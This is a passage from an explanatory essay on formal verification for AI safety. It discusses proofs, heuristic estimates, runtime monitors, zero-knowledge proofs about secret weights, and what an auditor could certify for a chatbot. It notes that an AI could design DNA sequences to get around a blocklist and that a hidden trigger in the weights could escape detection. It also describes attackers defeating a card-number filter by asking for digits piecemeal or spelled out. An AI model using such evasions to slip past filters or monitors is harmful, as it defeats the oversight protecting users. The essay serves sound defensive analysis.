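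Their better reply is that a whole system may have a safety property that is easy to state even when its parts have none. For example, "the car hits nothing" is a statement about positions and speeds, even though no formula defines "this picture contains a pedestrian". This helps with cars and robots, whose accidents are physical events, but much less with a chatbot, which does harm through what people do with its answers.

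### Models of the physical world

Even a well-defined property may depend on physical processes that nobody can model accurately. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that claims about physical machines are only estimates. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but that proof didn't cover a broken transistor or the landing itself. In one analysis of Mars missions, software accounted for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure.

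Proofs about biology are harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating them would also require detailed data about their initial state.

This is a strong objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's requirement that designs be provably safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a narrower property, that a DNA synthesis machine can't make certain pathogens. A machine that rejects every sequence on a fixed list doesn't need a model of the body. But it would still make dangerous sequences that aren't on the list, including any that an AI system designed to get around the list.

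Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The guarantee can account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 - ε)^n.

If a controller makes one decision per second and ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 92 percent for a day but only 7 percent for 30 days. The controller may be much more reliable than the proof establishes. The value of ε also has to come from measurement or judgment, so Dickson is right that the final figure is an estimate. The estimate can still be useful because it separates doubts about the world from doubts about the controller.

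Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not much with modelling and specification until it was too late. AI's recent successes in writing proofs are consistent with the first part of this forecast but don't settle the second.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Another objection is that proofs about large networks are infeasible even for well-defined properties. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verifiers. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a proof which treats floating-point numbers as real numbers is irrelevant to the model that runs. The second claim is true of some networks built to deceive a verifier, but rarely of honestly trained ones.

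Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, gives a deeper reason in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). A proof has to allow for every way in which parts of a network might interact, including interactions that don't matter in practice. The worst-case errors add up, as they did in the compact proofs about small transformers. Avoiding this would require proving that the parts don't interact in ways that compound the errors, and proving a lack of structure is notoriously hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nearly everyone expects it.

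Hilton proposes heuristic explanations instead of proofs. These rest on the assumption that quantities are unrelated unless someone has found a relationship, and they produce a best estimate rather than the worst-case limit a proof would give. New evidence can overturn the estimate.

In the example network, b1 and b2 are uncorrelated if the inputs are uniformly random. Treating them as independent gives a probability of about 1.3 percent that y reaches 2.5. However, b1 + b2 = 2 × x1, which is never more than 2. Including this relationship lowers the estimate to the correct value of zero.

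To measure the quality of an explanation, Hilton adds up how surprising the explanation is and how surprising the behaviour remains once it is known. One example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true/false inputs that always outputs "true":

- With no explanation, 256 "true" outputs in a row amount to 256 bits of surprise, one for each possible input.
- Noticing that the last gate is an "or", which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, reduces the total to about 107 bits.
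- Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other reduces it to 23 bits, all of them for describing the pattern.

The last explanation is also a proof, but Hilton doesn't expect explanations of large networks to be proofs. The explanations also don't have to make sense to people. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes explanations that are meant for an algorithm to read and may be as large as the network itself.

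In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that estimates the average output of a network with random weights from those weights, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate some probabilities about 100 times smaller than a similar amount of sampling could detect.

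Training creates structure that this method doesn't yet handle. A researcher at ARC wrote in June 2026 that the group didn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use such structure in an estimate. In *Returning to ARC*, published that August, ARC's new executive director estimated about a 10 percent chance that ARC would achieve its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses its researchers.

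Even if ARC succeeds, an estimate will be weaker evidence than a certificate. A checker can confirm that a proof has no gaps, but the accuracy of an estimate depends on how well the search behind it finds structure. If a developer has hidden a trigger in the weights and the search misses it, the estimated risk could be far too low. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training, which an outside auditor could do only with the developer's cooperation.

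### Verifying code instead of networks

Supporters of proofs mainly reply that large networks should be left unverified and not deployed directly. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary programs with proofs. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that language models given a formal specification produced verified code for 27 percent of tasks in the language Lean, 44 percent in Rust and 82 percent in Dafny. When the models only had to complete proofs for Dafny code supplied by people, their success rate was higher, having risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

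These tests start from a formal specification, so they don't show that an AI system can convert a language model's skill at conversation, or a vision network's ability to recognise people, into a verifiable program. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can express a larger share of their knowledge as code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit code will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and expects developers to keep using networks for them.

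Combining a large, unverified network with a small verified program avoids part of this dispute. The network proposes actions, and the program decides whether to allow them. For example, a network could drive a car while a monitor checks that the car can always stop before the next obstacle, and brakes if it can't. The proof covers the monitor and the brakes, so it doesn't depend on how complicated the network is. Amazon's checks on chatbot answers have a similar design, though they rely on language models to translate the text.

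Monitoring works when a short rule separates safe actions from unsafe ones and the monitor gets accurate information. If a neural network estimates the distance to an obstacle from camera images, the monitor's safety check depends on that network's accuracy.

### Proofs about secret weights

Checking an ordinary certificate requires the network, but many developers keep their weights secret. Dickson raises the related problem that a user who receives a proof about an online chatbot can't tell whether it describes the system that is answering.

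A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to you again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours were the same, you would have to guess, and the chance of twenty right answers in a row would be about one in a million. The friend never learns which ball is which colour.

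The developer of a network first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the committed weights have some property, and further proofs can show that the same weights produced particular answers. *TeleSparse* (2025) develops proofs that an output came from a network with a public architecture and secret weights. Combined with a commitment, such proofs would meet Dickson's objection for an online model without anyone inspecting the developer's computers. However, the developer would have to produce a proof for every answer that mattered.

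*Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) presents ZKUNSAT, a protocol for proving the unsat answers of SAT solvers. The developer needs an ordinary resolution proof, in which each step combines two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, so "a or b" and "a or not b" give "a". The protocol shows that the steps are valid and end in a contradiction, without revealing them.

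ZKUNSAT's main purpose is to prove that secret programs are safe. This also requires a proof that the hidden formula describes the right program, which *Privacy-preserving SAT Solving* treats as a separate problem. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, extended the approach to SMT solvers. Picid writes its network proofs in an SMT format, so a similar system might be able to hide those proofs too.

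Other teams have built zero-knowledge proofs specifically for neural networks. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies the fairness of fully connected networks. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proved a fairness property of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Its method computes a limit on unfairness from quantities such as how much each weight matrix can stretch its input, which is probably why it can handle such a large model. If the limit is loose, a fair model may fail to get a certificate.

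For local robustness, *Certified but Private* (2026) introduces PANDA, which runs the bound propagation method CROWN inside a zero-knowledge proof. CROWN suits this use because it follows a fixed series of calculations without searching. PANDA also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh. However, it will fail to certify some robust networks because it doesn't use case splits.

*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the test input secret. The model's owner and the data's owner compute CROWN's bounds together, which takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds depending on the model and the connection. The security guarantee holds even if each side tries to learn the other's data from the messages, but it assumes that both follow the protocol, so it does not protect against a developer who cheats.

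A developer who can't prove a property of a network openly can't prove it in zero knowledge either. Ammann's list of problems that still need work includes certificates that organisations can exchange without exposing sensitive information.

### What an auditor could certify about an AI assistant

Suppose a shop runs an assistant built on a large language model and claims that the assistant never reveals a customer's card number. The evidence an auditor could ask for depends on exactly what the claim means.

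| Version of the claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The shop's systems never give the model a stored card number | A proof about ordinary software |
| No single message contains a stored number written as digits | A proof about a short filter program |
| A small classifier flags requests for card numbers | Solver proofs for chosen regions of inputs, but not for every possible wording |
| No conversation reveals a number in any form | Needs a definition of "reveals" |
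| The model itself, without a filter, never outputs a stored number | Needs a much smaller model, or tests and estimates in place of a proof |
| The model never *tries* to reveal a number | Needs a definition and different evidence, such as studies of the model's internal workings |
| The audited model is the one that customers use | Zero-knowledge proofs for smaller models, inspections for larger ones |

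The first version gives the most protection. If the payment system replaces each card number with a random reference before the model sees it, the model can't reveal the stored number in any language or code. The proof doesn't involve the network, so the network's size makes no difference. But the proof assumes that numbers reach the model only through the payment system, and customers sometimes type their card numbers into a chat.

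The filter is easier to get around. An attacker could ask for four digits at a time, or for the number in words, and every message would still satisfy the property. The auditor could extend the definition to cover whole conversations and spelled-out numbers, but it would still cover only the tricks that someone has thought of.

Testing can put an upper bound on how often the unfiltered model leaks. If reviewers find no leaks in a million randomly chosen conversations, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3 in a million. At 10 million conversations a month, that allows up to about 30 leaks a month. The bound applies only if customers behave as they did during the test, and an attacker who finds a prompt that causes a leak can use it repeatedly.
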